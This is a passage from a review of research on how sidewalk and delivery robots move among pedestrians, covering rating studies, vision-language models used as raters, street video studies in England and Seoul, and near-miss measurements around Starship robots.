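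Sociability scores did not differ significantly between the overhead view (4.0) and the near view (3.7), but the nod hid part of the difference. From overhead, the learned path scored 3.99 with or without the nod. From the near position, the nod raised its score from 3.50 to 4.48, although the robot also slowed to 60% of its normal speed while nodding, which may explain some of the increase. Without the nod, the learned path scored about half a point lower from the near position than from overhead, and the conventional path scored three-quarters of a point lower.

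Raters' scores for the two planners also differed from the near pedestrian's view. The learned planner, which changed lane earlier, scored 3.50 for sociability, and the conventional one scored 3.15. From overhead, the scores were 3.99 and 3.90. The researchers did not correct this comparison, or the one for the nod, for the number of tests they ran, so both need repeating. If the results hold up, raters looking down at a scene will miss some differences that a reward model is supposed to learn.

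Agrawal and colleagues also object to asking people which of two paths is better, because the answer does not show that either is acceptable. In their own ratings of paths seen from close up, the learned path beat the conventional one, but both scored below 4, the middle of the scale. A reward model trained on that comparison would favour the learned path, with no information that people were lukewarm about it.

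Rating scales also have a weakness, since one person's 4 may be another person's 5. Comparisons avoid this problem, so they are worth keeping. Researchers could ask raters which clip is better and then whether they would accept the robot's behavior in that clip on their own street.

### From a screen to a museum

Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared people watching a robot on a screen with people in the same room as it. They tested the robot's signals but not comfort or choice of path. The robot was a wheeled base that gave five messages, such as that it was about to turn or that something was blocking its way. One version used a strip of lights, and the other used the gestures, gaze and speech of a small humanoid mounted on the base.

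The researchers analysed answers from 97 people who watched videos online and 139 who saw the robot at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. Both groups chose the robot's meaning from six options, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The online group averaged 65% correct and the museum group 35%, and the gap was larger for the lights. Across both settings, 33% of answers correctly identified that a sweeping yellow light, modelled on a car's indicator, meant a coming turn, compared with 77% when the humanoid pointed and said "Turning left."

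The 30-point drop may not be due only to physical presence. The museum visitors were different people from the online group. They watched in groups of 5 to 30, from various angles, and could not replay the message as the online group could. Schreiter and colleagues also cite a 2025 meta-analysis in which differences between real and virtual robots were often subtle and depended on context. The drop therefore can't serve as a general rule for converting online scores into real ones. People would probably do worse on a busy pavement than in the museum, where screens closed off the area, a sound marked the start and end of each message, and an experimenter controlled the robot.

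### Changing the robot and leaving the people alone

A robot's rating can go up because it moved better or because the scene was easier. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions*, Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by changing only the robot's motion. They began with 2,964 eight-second recordings of 60 people following a robot through a virtual warehouse and rating its competence from 1 to 5 as they went.

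The researchers used these recordings to build a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of what affects what, with a table of probabilities for each link. In their diagram, perceived competence depends on whether the robot gets closer to its goal, how it turns, how much it turns in total and which way it faced at the start. The network predicted whether a follower would give a high rating (4 or 5) with 83.5% accuracy for followers it had not been trained on. When it predicted a low rating, a search tried the smallest changes to the robot's motion first and stopped when the predicted chance of a high rating passed 90%. The new motion usually took the robot more directly to its goal.

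In March 2026 Diehl and colleagues reported a study in which 80 online participants each watched 20 overhead clips, with arrows representing the robot, the follower and the pedestrians. Half the clips showed the robot's original motion and half showed the altered motion. In scenes where the network had correctly predicted a low rating, the average competence rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59. In scenes where it had wrongly predicted a low rating, the average rose from 2.69 to 3.42. Because only the robot's motion differed between the two versions of each scene, this is good evidence that the motion caused the change in opinion.

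However, the follower and pedestrians in the altered clips kept their original movements. If the new motion took the robot across a pedestrian's path, the pedestrian kept walking as though the robot were still on its original course. A real person might have stopped, stepped aside or sped up. In one clip, the robot moved steadily away from its follower, who was still walking at the pace the original robot had set. The study therefore cannot show how people would have reacted to the better-rated motion, or whether they would have had to do more to avoid the robot. Hirose and colleagues' predictor addresses the human reactions missing from these clips by estimating a person's path under different robot plans.

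The participants were also asked how competent the follower found the robot, not how competent they found it themselves. Competence is different from comfort, since a robot that drives briskly between two friends in conversation may look very competent and still make them uncomfortable. The network contained no walls or pedestrians, and in one of the 20 scenes the altered robot headed for a wall.

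In a follow-up, *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026) ran a reduced version of the network on a real robot in the corridors of a Swedish university. A standard planner drove until the network predicted less than a 50% chance that the robot looked competent. The network then set the speed and turn for one second before checking again. Over ten runs of each kind, predicted competence rose from 25% to 65% at corners and from 74% to 88% around obstacles. It fell from 93% to 81% on straight runs, where the standard planner was already doing well, and the network sometimes steered the robot towards a wall.

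Those scores came from the same network that was adjusting the steering, so they are weak evidence that the robot improved. The researchers separately labelled 57 stretches of the standard planner's driving as competent or not, and the network's classifications agreed closely with theirs (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment shows that a model fitted to virtual-reality ratings can run on a real robot, but it doesn't show what bystanders would think of the robot, because nobody who met it in the corridor gave a rating.

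### What most papers measure

Even these partial checks are uncommon. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues, 2025) found 130 papers from January 2020 to July 2025 in one engineering database and analysed the 85 that proposed a navigation algorithm. Sixteen of the 85 surveyed people who had encountered the robot in person, and only six of those also asked about a competing algorithm. The other ten asked only about the new system, so the answers could not show that it was better than an existing one.

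Most papers relied on numbers calculated from the robot's path. Sixty-six used non-social measures such as success rate, travel time and path length, and 46 used social ones. The most common social measures were the smallest distance to a person, the share of the trip spent outside people's personal space, a penalty for entering that space and the estimated risk of a collision. These social measures are easy to reproduce, but they are close to the hand-written norms that preference learning was meant to improve on. The smallest distance to a person is the same whether the robot approaches in full view or silently from behind.

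Of the 69 papers that reported any measure, 36 gave no reason for choosing the measures they used. Twenty-six papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but 22 of them used at most two measures or at most two rival algorithms, which makes superiority easy to claim. Eighteen papers acknowledged that no method is likely to perform best on every measure, mostly because comfort and safety have to be balanced against efficiency.

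Chhetri and colleagues do not say how many of the tests used simulation and how many used real robots. Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues (2025), in *Social robot navigation*, divide real-world tests into demonstrations that a system works, laboratory studies with a repeatable procedure, and field studies among uninstructed pedestrians, which are the only tests that involve true bystanders. A later review, *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), still found few real-world benchmarks and highlighted one that uses human ratings.

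### Vision-language models as observers

Human ratings take time and money to collect, so researchers are interested in using software to produce them. Guo and colleagues suggest that vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, could supply richer rewards than SocialNav's hand-written rules. A model's interpretation of an encounter would first need to roughly match people's.

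Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, tested this with 60 scenes from SCAND's campus recordings. The scenes lasted 2.5 seconds and contained almost seven people on average. The researchers wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they moved and how they and the robot were responding to each other. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. The main score, the probability of agreement, is

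PA = (1/N) × Σ s_q

where N is the number of questions and s_q is the share of people who gave the same answer to question q as the model. If three out of five people thought a pedestrian was yielding to the robot and the model agreed, it would score 0.6 on that question. Always giving the most popular answer produces the highest possible score, which was 0.74 because people often disagreed.

| Source of answers | All questions | Positions | Movement over time | Social interaction |
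|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model overall | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The best model agreed with the human respondents slightly more often than a single person did, even on social questions. It was an adequate stand-in for one online rater but fell well short of a panel. The rules used little more than the pedestrians' tracked positions, yet they beat the model in every category. Either many of the social questions have simple geometric answers, or the model made poor use of its input, or both.

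These models are several generations old. Newer ones may well score higher than the rules, but no scores for them seem to have been published. A better score would still measure agreement with people watching a short recording, so it would have the same problems that Agrawal and Schreiter found with ratings gathered at a distance.

### Learned, geometric and hybrid planners

Whether learned planners appear better than conventional ones depends heavily on the test. Alyassi and colleagues ran three conventional planners and six learned ones through six simulated scenarios. The learned planners were generally more successful in doorways, at intersections and in open spaces, and about equally successful in corridors. They also tended to stay further from people. They achieved these results even though the conventional planners had perfect knowledge of the map and of everyone's position.

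But the learned planners had trained in the same simulator, with extra practice on the scenarios they handled worst. The simulated people followed standard crowd formulas, which Alyassi and colleagues warn do not capture the varied ways people respond to robots. The planner labelled "imitation learning" learned from another planner's successful runs rather than from human demonstrations. The benchmark is good evidence that learning helps a robot deal with simulated crowds, but it did not measure whether anyone found the robot considerate.

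Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, used real recordings and reached a less favourable view of learning. They gave four geometric planners the same situations that SCAND's human drivers had faced. These planners calculate paths from maps and penalties that engineers define. Each planner had to reach a point ten metres ahead on the driver's route. The researchers calculated the Hausdorff distance between the two paths, which is the furthest that any point on either path lies from the other path. If the driver swings 1.4 metres around someone and the planner goes straight, the distance is about 1.4 metres.

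A common planner called move_base came within one metre of the driver's path in just over 80% of situations. It did better than the three planners designed to account for people. In about 5% of situations, the geometric planners were more than three metres from the driver's path. These situations often required an understanding of the scene. For example, a robot might need to approach a queue slowly and rely on people to make room.

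The 80% figure probably overstates how well move_base performs. A one-metre tolerance is large for passing people. On the 1.5-metre pavement, a path straight into a pedestrian would fall within a metre of the path the driver took to avoid them. The measure also leaves out timing, so a robot that waits for people to pass and one that pushes through them can have identical paths. Still, the result suggests that much of SCAND is ordinary movement that requires no special social skill.

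Raj and colleagues also trained a policy by behaviour cloning. It beat move_base on SCAND recordings it had not seen, but its performance fell sharply in new encounters staged in a laboratory, while move_base did about as well as before. This is compatible with Alyassi's results, because those planners did well in scenarios like the ones they had trained on. The cloned policy's result matters more for a robot moving to a new city.

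Raj's team proposed a hybrid that uses move_base by default and switches to the cloned policy when a classifier predicts that move_base would depart from what a human driver would do. They tested all three systems on a wheeled robot at George Mason University and a four-legged one at the University of Texas at Austin. Ten people took part in each scenario and completed a short questionnaire after every run. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

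| Robot and scenario | move_base | Cloned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled, head-on approach | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Wheeled, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Wheeled, doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Four-legged, head-on approach | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Four-legged, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Four-legged, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

The hybrid came first in four of the six rows and close behind move_base in the other two. With the cloned policy, the wheeled robot sometimes failed to reach its goal, and the researchers had to intervene to prevent collisions. As a sensible precaution, the hybrid switched back to move_base whenever the robot came within a set distance of an obstacle. That geometric planner therefore probably handled the tightest passes, where Wang's participants had noticed the benefit of a learned norm.

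Raj and colleagues wrote that companies were reluctant to use learned planners because these are hard to test, explain and debug. They based this on their own understanding of the industry, not on a survey. The claim looks less secure in 2026, because Serve has moved towards end-to-end learning and a learned policy has been demonstrated on a Coco robot. Serve puts rule-based limits around its learned components, which is broadly the hybrid idea. But it is still unclear whether any commercial fleet uses a learned policy to decide who yields, so the reluctance may have eased without disappearing.

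### From the test to the street

Unlike bystanders, the people in these studies had agreed to take part, which could bias the ratings. In the Bonn study, people who were more anxious about interacting with robots rated the robot as less sociable, and anxiety accounted for 39% of the variation between participants. If anxious people are less likely to volunteer, the average rating will be too favourable.

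Participants are also paying attention. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), online raters watched ten clips of about ten seconds each and had to pass an attention check. Such checks make survey data more reliable, but the careless viewers they identify may be the closest match for the Seoul pedestrians who did not look down at the robots.

Exposure in these experiments is short. Diehl's participants finished their 20 clips in about 15 minutes, while a nurse may meet the same robot every shift for months. First ratings may include a novelty effect that fades as people get used to the robot, or irritation could build up with repetition. A single session cannot show which will happen.

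Staged encounters also leave people more room than a crowded pavement does. The Bonn scene had six pedestrians in an open walking area, and Raj's participants met the robot in a planned approach, crossing or doorway. On a crowded pavement, a person who steps away from the robot may step into someone else's path, so the same passing distance can be harder to tolerate.

Disabled people are largely missing from this evidence. Diehl's team recruited only people with normal or corrected vision, and all the Bonn participants reported the same. A blind pedestrian cannot see a head nod and may depend on motor noise, which the virtual robot did not make. A wheelchair user cannot turn sideways to let a robot through, and may need the level pavement the robot occupies.

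Online raters lose nothing if the robot behaves badly. Diehl's participants received three dollars whichever way the robot went. Someone who may miss a bus because a robot is waiting on the kerb ramp is likely to judge the same manoeuvre more harshly than an online rater would.

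## Video studies of pedestrians and delivery robots

Researchers can learn a good deal from what pedestrians do when they meet a delivery robot, even though a pedestrian has not agreed to rate the robot and may hardly look at it. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) filmed Starship's robots making deliveries in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, then analysed the recordings moment by moment.

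The researchers used ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies how people carry out everyday activities, such as queuing or crossing a road, so that others can recognise what they are doing. For example, if a pedestrian slows and moves to one side, and the person coming the other way speeds up through the gap, the second movement shows how that person understood the first. The researchers analysed encounters with robots in the same way. They grouped similar clips, discussed them with colleagues and picked a few to describe in detail.

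### Three days behind the robots

The robots have six wheels, stand about knee-high and weigh roughly 35 kilograms. Starship had run them in Milton Keynes since 2018 and in Northampton since 2020, so many residents had probably seen one before. The researchers could not tell how many times a particular pedestrian had encountered one.

Reeves and Cantarutti filmed on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. They either ordered something and followed the robot from the shop to the drop-off point, or followed a robot that was already out. One filmed close up on a phone while the other recorded a wider view with a GoPro. Pelikan spent a week in Tallinn, Estonia, checking the observations from England against the robots there.

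The 2023 paper reports about 12 hours of video, while Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025), in *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, report about 6 hours from the same three days. Neither paper explains the difference, but it is probably because the 12 hours include footage from two cameras that recorded the same six hours of street life. The two papers share some scenes, so they are two analyses of one set of recordings and should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

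This evidence is only an indirect test of learned norms, because the researchers could not tell what controlled each movement. In *Whose Perspective are We Studying in Ethnographic HRI?*, a short paper on their method, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) recall that when a robot stood still for a long time and then suddenly moved very differently, they suspected a remote takeover but had no way to check.

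### People at work on the pavement

In one clip, a window cleaner sees a robot coming, stops work and makes room. The robot slows down as it reaches the gap, perhaps because the gap is narrow. The cleaner says "come on, then", possibly to the researcher with the camera, and then says "hurry up" and gives the robot a little kick.

The cleaner was following the ordinary courtesy that someone blocking the pavement pauses to let another person by. In return, the other person passes promptly, often with a glance or a smile. The robot instead slowed down and gave no acknowledgement. Slowing down near a person in a tight space is a sensible safety rule, but the cleaner had already made the space safe, so slowing down prolonged the interruption. A robot that could recognise the offer would have had a reason to speed up slightly.

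On the recording, the cleaner kicks the robot after doing everything needed to let it through. The kick looks more like hurrying along a slow colleague than an attack, though a researcher counting attacks on robots might have included it.

The restaurant worker's encounter lasts about ten seconds. The worker is putting a cone in front of an open basement door while a colleague passes up a second cone through a hatch. As the robot approaches, the worker looks at it and pulls back a trolley. The robot stops and turns right, and the worker pulls the trolley in further. The robot then moves briefly left before making a larger turn to the right, and the worker pulls in the front of the trolley. The worker goes back to the cones only when there is enough room, still watching the robot.

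The norm is that people who take up part of the pavement for their work leave a way through, and people passing by choose a way round and stick to it. The worker made way three times because the robot had not clearly chosen a route and kept to it. For a pedestrian, the worker would probably have had to adjust once or not at all. The robot delayed the placing of the cones only slightly, but they were there to protect the work area around an open basement.

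Wheelie bins also caused repeated stops of 30 to more than 60 seconds, and one set of scaffolding caused a stop of a minute. Local people can see from a row of bins that it is collection day and that the bins will soon be gone. Pelikan and colleagues argue that such objects carry information about who put them there and how long they will stay, and that a robot misses this if it treats them simply as obstacles. They also found that the robots treated people working on the street much like objects.

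### Walking in pairs and groups

In one clip, two people are walking side by side on a pavement just wide enough for two as a robot comes towards them, with a lamp post between them and the robot. Well before they meet it, one person moves in front of the other, and they walk along the kerb in single file, squeezing past the post as the robot goes by. In another clip, a pedestrian caught between a robot and a lamp post twists sideways and lifts a bag out of the way.

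Reeves and colleagues compare the pair's behaviour with a norm that the sociologists Ryave and Schenkein described in 1974, in which a person walking alone goes round people walking together. The robot was alone, so by that norm it should have gone round the pair, but it gave no sign that it had recognised them as a pair or was leaving them room.

The narrow pavement, however, weakens the clip as evidence of unequal treatment, because many pairs would also fall into single file there for a human stranger who had nowhere else to go. A scene on a wide pavement outside a grocery shop is stronger evidence. Three people walking together meet a robot that drives straight at them, although it has plenty of space on either side. They spread into an arc around it, it brakes abruptly, and they close up again once they are past. Lack of room cannot explain why the group went round the lone traveller,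 when the norm is for the lone traveller to go round the group.

### Braking for no visible reason

A pedestrian with a shopping bag follows a few metres behind a robot for about 12 seconds, keeping a steady distance. The robot slows sharply and drifts left, then speeds up a little and drifts back right, and the gap closes. As the robot crosses markings on the ground, it brakes so hard that its rear wheels leave the ground. The pedestrian stops, throwing out an arm for balance, then steps left to overtake. The robot starts moving again, and the pedestrian finally gets past on the right as they near a road crossing.

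Pedestrians rely on the person in front to keep a fairly even pace and to stop for reasons that those behind can see or guess. Someone who stops suddenly to look in a shop window also breaks this norm, but anyone following can see the window. The researchers could find nothing on the street to explain the robot's stop. They reported seeing many such moments and experiencing them while following the robots themselves.

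This is a failure of legibility, because the robot's movement gave no indication of what it was about to do. The robot may have been braking to avoid a collision, for which a quick stop is the safe choice, but a shorter stopping distance leaves the person behind less time to react. If Starship's robots stop in about 20 centimetres from walking pace, as Serve reports for its own, a person one metre behind and walking at 1.4 metres per second has 1.2 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, to notice, react and stop. A robot that braked more gently for doubtful obstacles, or showed a brake light before slowing, would give that person longer. Gentler braking would also mean a longer stopping distance when a child really did run out in front.

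Other robots also stop in confusing ways. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed six hours of two floor-cleaning systems at work in a large European airport. They draw on the "halting problem" from research on self-driving cars, in which a vehicle stops and nobody nearby can tell why or whether it is giving way. The people around it then stop too, unsure whether to go or wait. Brown and colleagues describe robots that can avoid collisions but don't fit smoothly into a public space.

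### Passing and crossing

The 2025 analysis sorts encounters into three kinds of movement: following and overtaking, passing head-on, and crossing paths. The near-trip is its example of following. In its closest head-on pass, a pedestrian and a robot are on the same line on a wide footpath. The robot brakes hard, again lifting its rear wheels, while the pedestrian keeps walking fast and swings round it at the last moment, almost touching it. The robot turns to avoid the pedestrian only after they have passed. Two people would normally have settled on sides earlier, each making a small, well-timed correction.

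In another head-on encounter, a pedestrian gives way completely. A robot moves into the middle of the pavement to get round a bin and the rubbish bags piled beside it. Someone pushing a buggy the other way has already moved over towards the shop fronts, but the robot keeps drifting towards the same side. The pedestrian moves right up against the shops, stops, waits for the robot to straighten up and pass, and blows out their cheeks in exasperation.

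In Britain, a person with a buggy can usually expect to go first where space is tight. The robot did not give way, or even hold its position after the buggy-pusher had made room for it to pass. The blown-out cheeks are useful evidence that something had gone wrong because they come from the person affected. In the single-file scene, the researchers had to infer the norm from their own knowledge of how people walk.

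The crossing scene takes place at the entrance to a shopping centre. One pedestrian walks quickly across the robot's path, making it brake hard. A second pedestrian, who has already stopped to let the robot through, sees it stop, hesitates, then takes the stop as an invitation and starts walking. The robot then sets off again, turning towards the second pedestrian, who hurries out of the way.

People who stop at a crossing point while someone else is waiting usually mean "after you", and they stay put until the other person has gone. The robot had stopped only because something was in its way. It didn't show whom the stop was for, and it didn't wait for the other person to take the turn it appeared to have offered. Pausing for a second or two before moving off might have prevented the confusion, but a robot that pauses after every stop would take longer to get through a crowd.

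### Unequal contributions

Reeves and colleagues prefer to say that people accommodate the robots in these encounters. They think "collaborating", the word robotics researchers often use, is misleading. When two strangers pass, each makes their own movement easy to read, reads the other's, and adjusts. In the clips, the people did all of this, often several steps ahead. The robots braked and steered in response to obstacles, sometimes too late to help, and the encounters were orderly only because people worked out what to do about the robots' movements.

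The argument is persuasive about coordination, but it doesn't show who moves more. In the closest head-on pass, the robot stopped completely while the pedestrian barely changed course, so the robot contributed more, measured by loss of speed. The robot did give way, but its stop was badly timed and hard to anticipate. An engineer would fix that with better prediction and smoother braking, whereas a robot that refused to give way would need a change in how its planner weighs the robot's time against a pedestrian's.

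Pelikan and colleagues conclude that people on the street make way for the robots. A delivery that Starship would record as a success may have depended on a cleaner pausing, a trolley moving and a couple changing formation. Most of these adjustments were so slight that a casual observer would miss them. The researchers also found that people mostly treated the robots as unremarkable, even while adjusting their paths around them.

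Their second conclusion is that accommodation does not imply acceptance. A person who steps round a robot may like it, resent it or have no opinion, because stepping round it is often just the quickest way past. People who accommodate also expect the other party to do something in return. The buggy-pusher gave way completely and was plainly annoyed. An operator that treated smooth trips as public approval would count this person as a supporter. Hirose and colleagues' counterfactual perturbation would register the stop but not the annoyance.

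### Density and time of day in Seoul

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, give a fuller account of their fieldwork in Seoul, where pedestrians consistently gave way to commercial delivery robots. They borrowed their method, which they call walk-along, from urban researchers who accompany people on their daily journeys. The robot set the route, pace and working hours. Over two weeks they spent more than 120 hours in the field, taking notes, photographs and video. They interviewed field operators and the owners and staff of 15 businesses, and had more than 30 short conversations with people who regularly shared the pavement with the robots, such as couriers, cleaners and residents.

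Robots had operated in both districts for at least 18 months, so the novelty had partly worn off. One is a business district in central Seoul with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day. Two to five robots worked there in a service area smaller than a football pitch, crossing a junction with traffic lights. The other is a newer district of homes and offices on the edge of the city, where two to six robots were out at a time in a service area of about 18 hectares. Different companies ran the robots in the two districts.

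Near-collisions were frequent in the business district. In the quieter district, many people stopped to watch, and some blocked a robot's way for fun or sympathised when it got stuck. Pedestrian density could explain the difference, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect because the districts also differed in their robots, routes and residents.

Comparing the same streets at different times gives somewhat better evidence. Cheon and Shin watched robots stop and honk repeatedly on crowded pavements during the lunch hour, while the same robots moved smoothly at quieter times. Office workers on their way to lunch called the robots a nuisance, but workers coming back sometimes patted them. Both the crowd and its mood had changed. Crowding probably makes accommodation harder because people need empty space to step into when they move away from a robot.

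Some shop owners stopped accepting robot orders at the busiest times. This spared their staff, but an operator's records may therefore contain relatively few trips from the conditions in which robots cause the most trouble. A policy trained or judged on those records would look better than if the robots had also worked at the busiest times.

Cheon and Shin call the general pattern "robot privilege", the unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots and not the reverse. Their best evidence is that the robots used the horn and recorded voice almost exclusively on people who blocked their path, and went silently round dogs, signs, delivery boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets who was absorbed in a phone, but quietly went round a barking dog.

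This goes further than the English clips, because it suggests that the robots could sometimes have gone round people but were designed in a way that made people move instead. A more charitable explanation is that people, unlike boxes, understand a horn, so asking them to move may be the quickest solution for everyone, much as a cyclist rings a bell. The robots did not get round every object either. One shopkeeper described a robot waiting at a parked bicycle until someone moved it. Even so, a polite pedestrian with room to walk round someone would not normally start by asking them to move.

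People who worked on these streets had learned to anticipate the robots and make room for them. One delivery driver knew that two robots came together at lunchtime and moved a cart aside for them. A leaflet distributor said, "That thing only goes straight. People go around." These habits make it harder to see the robots simply as an imposition. Many of the same workers had noticed the robots' limits but were still fond of them, and described them as *giteukhada*, a Korean word that roughly means "admirable" and that older people often use to praise a child for finishing an errand.

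It is unclear how much of the robots' behaviour in Seoul was autonomous, because field operators in ordinary clothes followed them with phones and controllers, ready to change their route or speed. The Seoul fieldwork, like the English recordings, therefore cannot show whether a learned norm had failed.

### Comparing robots with people

These studies all show how accommodation happens, but none measures how often. The English researchers selected clips that were clear examples, and they avoid counting on principle because they want to describe events as the people involved understood them. One good clip is enough to prove that a successful delivery can depend on a bystander's help, but finding out whether this happens on every trip or one in 50 requires studies that measure [how often people take evasive action].

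Two fieldworkers with cameras walked behind the robot, taking up space and attracting attention, so some pedestrians may have made room for all three. The window cleaner may have performed a little for the camera. Neither fieldworker was disabled, and they acknowledge that this limited what they noticed.

The larger difficulty is that pedestrians routinely accommodate one another. They fall into single file, turn their shoulders and wait for people with buggies. Finding that they also do this for robots does not show that robots impose anything extra. To show that, researchers need to know how pedestrians would have responded to a person in the robot's place.

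One way to make the comparison is to calculate the pedestrian's share of the adjustment in each encounter:

s = a_p / (a_p + a_o)

Here a_p is how far the pedestrian moves off their original line and a_o is how far the other party moves. If a pedestrian steps 40 centimetres aside and a robot moves 10, s is 0.8. When two people meet, their shares add up to 1, so the average over both of them is always 0.5, even if only one of them moves aside. An average of 0.8 for people meeting robots would therefore be a clear sign of imbalance. The total distance moved would also matter, because 80% of a tiny adjustment is still tiny. A fuller measure would include changes in speed as well, because sideways movement alone would barely register the buggy-pusher's stop.

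In a laboratory experiment reported in *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) had seven people walk across a gymnasium while a robot 1.42 metres tall crossed their path. The robot moved at a steady 1.4 metres per second and never gave way. The researchers calculated whether the walker or the robot would reach the crossing point first if neither changed speed or direction, then recorded which one did.

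In 70 of 243 trials (29%), walkers who were on course to pass first gave way to the robot instead, and the reverse never happened. In earlier experiments with pairs of people, both adjusted, the one passing second adjusted more, and the order was usually settled well before they met. Walkers who gave up their place to the robot also had to make the largest adjustments. They changed the predicted gap between themselves and the robot by a median of 0.90 metres, compared with 0.46 metres for those who had been due to pass second from the start.

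Vassallo and colleagues suggest that people saw crossing in front of the robot as risky, because it was heavy and they did not know how it would behave. The experiment had only seven participants, six of them men, and the human comparison came from earlier studies. A robot that visibly slowed down might have produced a different result. Still, the experiment shows that people gave up a turn that was theirs, a burden that the street videos could not distinguish from ordinary politeness.

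On a real street, researchers would also have to decide which person to compare the robot with. Someone walking alone can turn sideways to fit through a gap, which a robot cannot do, and people may make more room for a person with a load. A fair comparison might be a courier pushing a trolley of the same width along the same route at the same time of day. If pedestrians gave the courier as much room as the robot, the robot's width would be the main problem. If they gave the courier less, the difference would point to how the robot moves or how people feel about it.

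Recordings of people can also show designers what a robot fails to do when it meets someone. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2022) watched how people get past each other in narrow corridors and identified two main movements, turning the body and sliding sideways. They programmed a robot to do both. The 23 participants preferred the robot to turn its body as it passed, but rated the sideways slide as warmer. Turning may save little space if a robot is as long as it is wide, so some of the benefit probably comes from showing the other person that the robot is making an effort.

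A new study in Stockholm could supply some of the missing evidence. In *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026) plan to film Starship's robots over two years on Södermalm, a district with narrow pavements, heavy foot traffic and snowy winters. Repeated visits could show whether residents' habits change with the seasons and with experience. Starship and the city are partners, which might make it easier to find out why a robot stopped. The researchers plan to follow robots, so they would also need recordings of people passing each other on the same pavements to work out how much of the accommodation is due to the robots.

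## Measured paths and near misses around robots

Researchers can measure how often people adjust to a robot only if they count uneventful encounters as well as striking ones. A fixed camera can record everyone who passes. The largest studies of this kind cover thousands of pedestrians and show that people often change course near robots. They provide weaker evidence on whether people would do the same for a person with a trolley.

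None of these studies tests a learned norm directly. The commercial robots ran software that their operators have not fully described, and people manually steered the moving robots in the Bonn and Stockholm studies.

### Post-encroachment time

Collisions are rare, so traffic researchers often count near misses instead. One common measure is post-encroachment time (PET), the seconds between one party leaving a crossing point and the other reaching it:

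PET = t₂ − t₁

Post-encroachment time (PET) is t₂ − t₁, where t₁ is the time when the first party leaves the point where two paths cross and t₂ is the time when the second party arrives there. If a robot leaves that point at 12:04:10.0 and a pedestrian arrives at 12:04:11.2, the PET is 1.2 seconds. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the pedestrian is about 1.7 metres away when the robot moves clear.

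Now suppose the pedestrian sees the robot coming, stops, and reaches the same point at 12:04:13.6. The PET rises to 3.6 seconds, so the encounter looks safer, but the pedestrian has lost 2.4 seconds. PET measures how closely two parties missed each other, not how much either gave way, so a pedestrian who gives way generously to a robot can produce an excellent score.

### Near misses at Northern Arizona University

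Gehrke, Russo and colleagues measured post-encroachment time (PET) for Starship's robots at Northern Arizona University in Flagstaff (*Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, 2022). Starship had run a fleet there since March 2019, at about 4 miles per hour (6.4 km/h). In autumn 2021 the researchers fixed cameras about three metres above the ground at ten busy sites and recorded for five days. They reviewed 187 hours of video from around mealtimes and class changes.

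Two reviewers watched every clip with a robot and looked for moments when a robot and a person passed through the same spot within five seconds of each other. If the reviewers' timings of this gap, called post-encroachment time (PET), differed by less than a second, they kept the lower figure, which makes the results look slightly more severe. They excluded encounters that a person had started on purpose, which left 201 interactions with an average PET of 2.79 seconds.

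Pedestrians accounted for 169 of these interactions, cyclists for 23, and others, such as people on e-scooters, for nine. Gehrke and colleagues called a PET of 1.5 seconds or less a dangerous conflict and one of up to 3 seconds a moderate conflict. Of the 192 interactions with pedestrians or cyclists, 106 were dangerous or moderate conflicts. Forty were dangerous, and 12 of those had a PET of zero.

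A distance of zero can mean that the robot touched someone or that part of a person's body was directly above it, which is possible because the robot is about knee-high. The researchers did not separate the two cases, so there could have been anywhere from zero to 12 collisions.

The traffic counts suggest that robots passed the cameras roughly 3,000 times, assuming every site contributed the same amount of video. On that estimate, about one pass in 15 led to an interaction and about one in 75 led to a dangerous conflict.

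"Dangerous" is a strong word for some of these encounters. The thresholds come from research on cyclists and turning cars, and Gehrke and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly arbitrary. Stepping into the road 1.5 seconds behind a car is a narrow escape, but someone who walks 1.5 seconds behind a 35-kilogram robot is about two metres away from it, and pedestrians often cross behind one another at that distance.

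That is also why the study needed a human comparison, which it lacks. The cameras recorded tens of thousands of people walking past each other on the same paths. If the researchers had measured PET for a sample of those encounters, readers could tell whether 2.79 seconds is unusually close. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the figures whether the robots made the paths more hazardous.

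### Who swerved and who stopped

Gehrke and colleagues grouped evasive manoeuvres by who reached the crossing point first. That could be the robot or the person, so their headline percentages combine robots and people. The two can be separated using the more detailed figures for the 169 pedestrians.

| What the pedestrian did | Robot arrived first | Pedestrian arrived first |
|---|---|---|
| Swerved | 51 | 54 |
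| Stopped or slowed | 6 | 0 |
| Sped up | 0 | 2 |
| Took no evasive action | 38 | 18 |
| Total | 95 | 74 |

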